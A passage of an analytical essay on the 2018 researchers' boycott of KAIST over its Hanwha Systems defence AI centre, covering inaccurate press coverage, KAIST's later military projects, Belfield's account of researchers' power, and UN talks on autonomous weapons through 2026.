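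If the submarine is unarmed and maps the seabed, there is no attack to control. If it is armed, an operator would have to approve each attack, which is difficult because seawater blocks ordinary radio signals within a few metres. Sound travels much further, but it is slow, carries little data and can reveal the submarine's position. The submarine could come up and raise an antenna to contact the operator, but this would cause delay and increase the risk of detection. A navy that wanted to avoid these problems could instead program the target types and area before departure and let the submarine attack on its own. It would then be an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, and nobody could call it back if circumstances changed.

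Some governments might argue that people still exercise meaningful control in this last case, because they chose the targets and the area in advance. This would not meet the Campaign's standard, which includes control over individual attacks. Shin's promise does not show which interpretation KAIST accepted.

The same navigation software could serve in all of these submarines. Better navigation could even make the problem slightly worse, because a submarine that surfaces for a GPS position can also receive orders while it is there, and one that navigates by the seabed and the magnetic field has less reason to come up. This does not show that KAIST was developing a weapon, but it explains why Walsh could accept the assurance and still have questions, since Hanwha Systems and the navy would make the decisions that matter after KAIST had finished its work.

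### What reporters called the centre and what they checked

The outlets had much the same material (the open letter, Shin's statement and Jun's February article), but some used it much more carefully than others.

| Outlet | Description of the centre or project | People quoted | Visible checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education | A centre with "alleged involvement" in killer robots | Shin, Walsh | Asked KAIST for a reply |
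| Reuters, in the Gulf Times | "What they called an AI weapons lab" | Shin, Walsh | Sought comment from both partners; listed the four projects |
| Fortune (Meyer) | A joint centre for AI-based missiles, submarines and quadcopters | Shin, Walsh (through CNN) | None |
| Discover (Hsu) | A "killer robot" project | Russell, Bengio, Shin | Interviewed the two signatories |
| Korea Times (Park) | A project to develop AI for military weapons | Spokesmen for both partners, Shin, Chang, Walsh | Compared KAIST's statements with earlier ones; asked Hanwha Systems about cluster munitions |
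| Korea Herald (Sohn) | "What they claimed was an AI weapons lab" | Shin | Asked or heard from KAIST how signatories had replied |

Reuters and the Korea Herald attributed the phrase "AI weapons lab" to the researchers. The South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build ‘killer robots’* used it without attribution. It also reported that the researchers had "confirmed" that the laboratory would not develop killer robots, though they had only Shin's promise.

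Reuters published an accurate list of the four projects on the first day, so other reporters could have checked the more alarming accounts against it. Park did the most checking. When Walsh spoke of four autonomous weapons projects, Park listed the centre's actual four tasks directly below the claim. Park also obtained the denial that Hanwha Systems made cluster munitions. Reuters had called the company one of South Korea's two makers of them, and Sohn still repeated this in the Korea Herald on 9 April.

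None of these reporters quoted a researcher who worked at the centre, or an independent specialist on what the tracking software could do. Cuthbertson (2018), in *Artificial intelligence researchers boycott South Korean university*, interviewed an outside expert for the Independent, but about hacked robots and Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

### How a general passage became a charge against KAIST

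The worst error in the coverage goes back to Jun's description of AI arms in general as weapons that "would search for and eliminate targets without human control". The signatories had left this description out of their open letter, but they used it in their closing statement, which Conn reproduced. They wrote there that, according to reports, KAIST was joining the competition "by developing weapons" of this kind. Jun had written both passages they quoted, but the signatories added the words "by developing", which turned a remark about a class of weapons into an account of KAIST's research. They also dated the report to the opening of the laboratory, which made it sound like an announcement. When they issued the statement, Shin had already denied any such plan, and they had accepted his denial.

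The Engineer reprinted this account almost unchanged but dropped the quotation marks, so readers could no longer see that someone had joined two passages. Sohn, in *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST*, more cautiously presented the same description as something the researchers "claimed", but Korean readers could not tell that the words came from another Korean newspaper.

Other reporters made similar errors before the closing statement was issued. Cuthbertson wrote on 5 April that KAIST had teamed up with a defence company "to develop 'killer robots'", and McCall (2018), in *AI Researchers Sign Open Letter Calling For Boycott Of South Korean University*, wrote that the university had opened a laboratory to explore the use of lethal autonomous weapons. In its report on the end of the boycott, Times Higher Education took submarines and "armed quadcopters" from Jun's general examples and described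 them as projects that Korean media had attributed to the centre.

Some reporters also misstated the demand. Cuthbertson wrote that the researchers would stay away until KAIST stopped developing autonomous weapons, which implies that it was developing them. HotHardware reported that they had implored KAIST to end its collaboration with Hanwha. By that account Shin had refused the demand, but he had met the one the researchers actually made.

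### "Terminated" or continuing

Two headlines contradict each other on the outcome. Hsu's article in Discover was headlined "Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project", while Park's in the Korea Times was headlined "Despite controversy, KAIST vows to develop 'AI weapons'". Park wrote before the boycott ended, but that does not explain the difference, because KAIST did not change its position on the centre between 5 and 9 April.

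Both headlines are misleading. KAIST terminated nothing, as Russell's remark about the contract in Hsu's own article shows. KAIST had said that it would continue its defence research and its work with Hanwha Systems, but it had not vowed to develop AI weapons. The Korea Times was more accurate, since the centre stayed open and its projects continued, but it put a phrase in quotation marks that KAIST had not used.

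Later accounts also described Shin's reply in different ways. TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* reported that KAIST "agreed" not to develop killer robots, which suggests a change of plan. Belfield wrote that the university "soon clarified" that it would not work on such weapons, which suggests a misunderstanding. Shin wrote that he wished to "reaffirm" KAIST's position, although Walsh had been asking him to state it since early March.

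## What KAIST and the researchers did afterwards

KAIST said in April 2018 that it would continue its defence research. Over the next eight years it took on much more, some of it with Hanwha companies.

### KAIST's defence work from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 KAIST was selected for the Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center. A notice from KAIST's electrical engineering faculty named one of its professors, Yong-Man Ro, as head and gave the project seven years, which would take it to about 2026. The centre was to lay the groundwork for core defence technologies and attract good researchers to the field. The notice does not name the technologies or mention Hanwha Systems, so the similar name is not evidence that this was the 2018 centre renamed.

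The faculty also announced a six-year defence laboratory with a budget of 3.6 billion won (about $3 million at the time), led by Hyun Myung. It was to study a "clustered unmanned" system, probably a swarm of uncrewed machines that coordinate their movements. The notice does not specify whether they would carry weapons. If they did, one operator might have to supervise many machines at once and be able to give each attack only a little thought. Walsh had asked how anyone could control a submarine that was out of contact, and a similar question applies to this project.

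In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed an agreement with KAIST's Graduate School of AI. Lee reports in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* that the two would look for research projects together and run joint trials of HAiQV, the company's AI platform. Hanwha Systems promised three years of support and said it would give the school's students preference for internships and jobs. Lee does not mention weapons. But the company's chief executive, Kim Yeon-cheol, said it wanted to recruit outstanding AI talent, and Shin's promise does not cover graduates' later work, so someone who learns object tracking at KAIST can use it in any weapon the company decides to build.

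The centre that provoked the boycott was a small part of a much older relationship between KAIST and the armed forces. KAIST also runs an Institute for Security Convergence Research with nine research groups, including one on missile defence and another on autonomous systems for uncrewed robots, according to its page on KAIST's website. Army officers can take master's and doctoral degrees there under a 2011 agreement. In 2021 the institute reported an agreement with the air force and another with Hanwha for a space research centre.

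Hanwha Aerospace, another company in the group, opened a research centre called the Autonomy Hub at KAIST on 26 July 2023 to develop self-driving technology for uncrewed military vehicles on rough ground. The centre's purpose was openly military, and KED Global's *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs* (2023) explained it partly by the falling number of soldiers. Lee Kwang-hyung, by then KAIST's president, attended the opening, and Hyun Myung joined the project.

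The most recent addition is a planned defence ministry hub in Daejeon, supported by KAIST, for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The ministry opened the first of five AI hubs in October 2026 at Pangyo, near Seoul (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). The others will cover command and control, maritime logistics, and automated target recognition for the air force.

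The announcements of 2019, 2020 and 2023 neither repeat the assurance nor mention the 2018 centre, so an outsider has to compare each project's description with Shin's words to judge whether it fits the promise. The omission does not show that KAIST had forgotten the promise, since partners opening a laboratory rarely list what they will not do there.

### The assurance and a vehicle that drives itself

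Russell had said that many signatories wanted to watch KAIST's work to see whether the declaration meant anything. The Autonomy Hub is a good test of that, because Hanwha Aerospace also makes a self-driving armed vehicle.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*, the hub had three tasks, scheduled to run until the first half of 2026. Its researchers would teach a vehicle to recognise its surroundings on rugged ground, plan a route that accounts for the terrain, and estimate its position when an enemy jams radio signals, all without prior information about the area.

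Hanwha's vehicle is the Arion-SMET, a four-wheeled carrier for about 450 kilograms of supplies. The company signed a mass-production contract with South Korea's arms procurement agency on 4 September 2026, and infantry units of the army and marines will receive the first vehicles in 2027. *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield* (Bahk, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of a demonstration in which the vehicle followed a walking employee with nobody at the controls and later drove itself to a preset destination. It also carried a remotely controlled 7.62-millimetre gun, which stayed aimed at a target while the vehicle moved.

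It is not known whether any of KAIST's work went into this vehicle. Both reports on the hub's opening mention the Arion-SMET only as a vehicle Hanwha had developed and used to collect driving data. Its development began in 2016, seven years before the hub opened. If Hanwha did use the hub's results, would KAIST have broken its word?

To drive, the Arion-SMET has to work out which ground it can cross, choose a route and steer. Shooting is a separate task, in which a person or a machine has to find a possible target, follow it, judge that it is hostile and decide to fire. The vehicle's AI can detect and track targets, but a human operator decides whether to engage them. Park Mae-hun, who heads the Hanwha research centre responsible, told reporters that an AI recommendation alone could not be used to open fire "without human verification".

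The hub's published tasks all concern driving. Shin had promised to avoid research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control, and a vehicle that drives itself while a soldier decides on every shot is not such a weapon. The research as described therefore does not break that promise, even if it was used in the Arion-SMET.

One objection is that driving and shooting rely on similar software. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that the technology for a ground robot to manoeuvre, detect enemy troops and fire on them already exists as an extension of work on self-driving cars and computer vision. An engineer could take a program that distinguishes rocks from bushes and retrain it to detect soldiers. But software from civilian driving research could be retrained in the same way.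 If shared methods were enough to break the promise, KAIST would have to give up much of its ordinary robotics research, which nobody had asked it to do.

Jamming is a harder problem because, as with the submarine, better navigation can make human control harder to keep. A vehicle that can find its position despite jamming can keep going where its operator may have lost contact with it. Without contact, the gun either doesn't fire or fires without a person's decision, and an army under attack may be tempted to let it fire.

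Even an operator who stays in contact may not decide very much. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human in the loop" increasingly describes someone who presses a button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. Whether the Arion-SMET's operator has real control depends on what the screen shows and how long the operator has to look at it, and Bahk's report covers neither.

KAIST would clearly break its promise if it wrote software to identify people as hostile and fire at them without an operator's decision. The promise rules out little else, so KAIST could still design the vehicle, the gun mount and the tracking software, as long as a person kept meaningful control over the firing.

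The Daejeon hub could be a harder case than the Autonomy Hub. Jhoo's report does not specify what the hub's AI agents would do, which might be ordering spare parts or assigning targets to weapons. Automated target recognition belongs to a different hub in southern Seoul, but the ministry plans joint research across all five hubs.

### The pledge of July 2018

In July 2018, three months after the boycott ended, the Future of Life Institute launched a pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. The signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 2,000 people and more than 150 organisations signed, many times the number who had signed the letter to KAIST.

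Walsh and his colleagues had threatened to boycott KAIST until it gave a promise, whereas the pledge's signatories made the promise themselves. The pledge therefore put no direct pressure on institutions that declined to sign, and nobody was appointed to check whether signatories kept it. It also left researchers to judge for themselves whether working on tracking software counts as helping to develop a weapon, a question the letter to KAIST had also left open.

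Other protests followed, mostly against companies. In a 2024 review of researchers' actions on autonomous weapons, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the 2017 letter from company founders, the letter to KAIST, and two protests by Google employees. KAIST is the only university on the list. They describe the KAIST letter as a protest against a new department "that merged academic and military research", which is broader than the signatories' objection.

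Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a less drastic step than a boycott. They want universities to treat military funding as many already treat corporate funding, by requiring ethics training and administrative oversight. Universities could still accept military money, but they would need clear rules on which projects are acceptable. These rules would apply before a university signs a contract, whereas the signatories learned of the KAIST centre from a newspaper after it had opened. The rules could also require the details that Shin left out of his assurance, such as what the partner may do with the results.

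### Belfield's account of researchers' power

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used the boycott as an example in a 2020 paper on activism by the AI community from 2013 to 2019. Belfield gives two main explanations for why AI researchers had won several disputes and considers whether they would keep winning.

The first treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a political science term for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a policy aim. Such a network persuades more easily when the issue is new and uncertain, when its members can reach decision-makers, and when they act early and are more united than their opponents. The boycott fits the point about timing well, because the centre was six weeks old when the letter came out and KAIST had little to undo.

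The second explanation is that specialists had bargaining power because they were scarce. Estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. They were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. But few specialists belonged to unions, and confidentiality agreements kept many from speaking publicly.

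Belfield also thought that a company's customers mattered. Google depends on the public, so it is more sensitive to public opinion than Palantir, a data company that relies on large clients. This helps explain why KAIST made the promise in 2018 and Hanwha Systems, which sold to armed forces, did not.

An appendix to the paper adds the idea of a veto player, someone whose agreement is needed for anything to change. Belfield argued that widespread research on autonomous weapons in the United States would need the consent of the government, managers and the employees who would do the work, and many employees refused. The signatories of the KAIST letter had no such veto, but the 25 KAIST researchers assigned to the centre could have stopped its work by refusing to do it.

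### How the account has held up

Belfield expected the researchers' influence to shrink somewhat but not to disappear. The supply of specialists would grow as more students finished doctorates, which would weaken their position unless demand grew as fast. A larger community might also be less united, because its members would not all have met at the same few conferences.

South Korea's defence programme suggests that researchers' scarcity gives them less power over military work than it once seemed to. On 1 December 2026 Hanwha Systems announced a contract to develop AI for the country's next command and control system by May 2030. 류 (2026) reported in *한화시스템, 전장 판단 돕는 국방 특화 AI 개발…2030년까지 구축* that the software will combine drone and satellite images, radio traffic and radar signals, assess threats, propose plans of action and recommend suitable weapons. The first of the 2018 centre's four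 projects was in the same field. The partners named in the report are technology companies, including Naver Cloud and NHN Cloud, and not KAIST. If KAIST had refused all military work after the boycott, Hanwha Systems could probably have found its engineers elsewhere.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the same point about autonomous weapons in general. They argue that the engineering talent needed to build them is neither scarce nor restricted, because many companies already make products with similar technology. Such weapons can also run on small, modest chips. If they are right, a boycott by leading professors would do little to stop a determined arms company, although it could still embarrass a university.

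The growth of the programme, including its five new hubs, does not refute Belfield, because the signatories never asked South Korea to give up military AI. They would have been defeated if university researchers had joined a project to build weapons that choose their own targets. Nothing in the published descriptions of KAIST's projects amounts to this, and Hanwha says that a person must verify a target before its vehicle fires. But it would be rash to credit the boycott, because an army has its own reasons to keep a person in charge of a gun that moves among its own soldiers.

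In the United States, Google decided in June 2018 not to renew the Pentagon contract that its staff had opposed, but OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses in early 2024. Google employees protested again that year over a contract with Israel. In early 2026, during a contract dispute, the US government pressed Anthropic to change terms of use that forbade fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic was defending the objection that Walsh's signatories had raised.

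Belfield's account seems to explain the KAIST episode well, provided one remembers that the signatories asked for little. The peace organisation PAX took the boycott as a sign that scientists can help to prevent such weapons. But bargaining power depends on how much the other side is asked to give up, and KAIST gave up little by promising not to build weapons that it said it had never meant to build. Nobody has tested whether the same 57 professors could have made KAIST end its contract with Hanwha Systems.

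### The UN talks and South Korea's position in late 2026

Governments still have no treaty on autonomous weapons, but the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to other delegates the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes the weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them and calls for "control and human judgment". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

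Shin's assurance was about what the centre intended to develop. At the group's final session, however, the chair explained that the experts' description depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its purpose, according to the United Nations transcript. On that reading, an Arion-SMET that could fire by itself would count as an autonomous weapon even if the army always required an operator's approval. The submarine that Walsh worried about would also count if a navy specified only a type of target and the submarine identified which ships belonged to it. Neither example would automatically be illegal, and both concern finished weapons, so the description would not settle whether a laboratory may write the software.

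Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The key phrase in KAIST's promise is therefore not much clearer in international law than it was in 2018.

In November the CCW's member states met to decide what to do with the report. The UN General Assembly had asked them to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that early on 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. The experts will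 continue drafting until 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

In a working paper for the CCW a year earlier, South Korea had called the expert group the most appropriate forum, wanted future discussions to stay within the convention and warned against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion" (Republic of Korea, 2025). The paper is mainly about procedure and does not repeat the concern about human control that the country's delegation had expressed in 2015. In separate comments on other military uses of AI, South Korea wrote of the technology's "extraordinary potential" in fields such as logistics, surveillance and command and control.

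Walsh had hoped the boycott would add urgency to the UN talks. Belfield credits AI researchers as a group with helping to bring autonomous weapons before the CCW, which happened in 2013, five years before the boycott. Belfield presents the boycott as an example of researchers organising among themselves and does not attribute any change in the talks to it.
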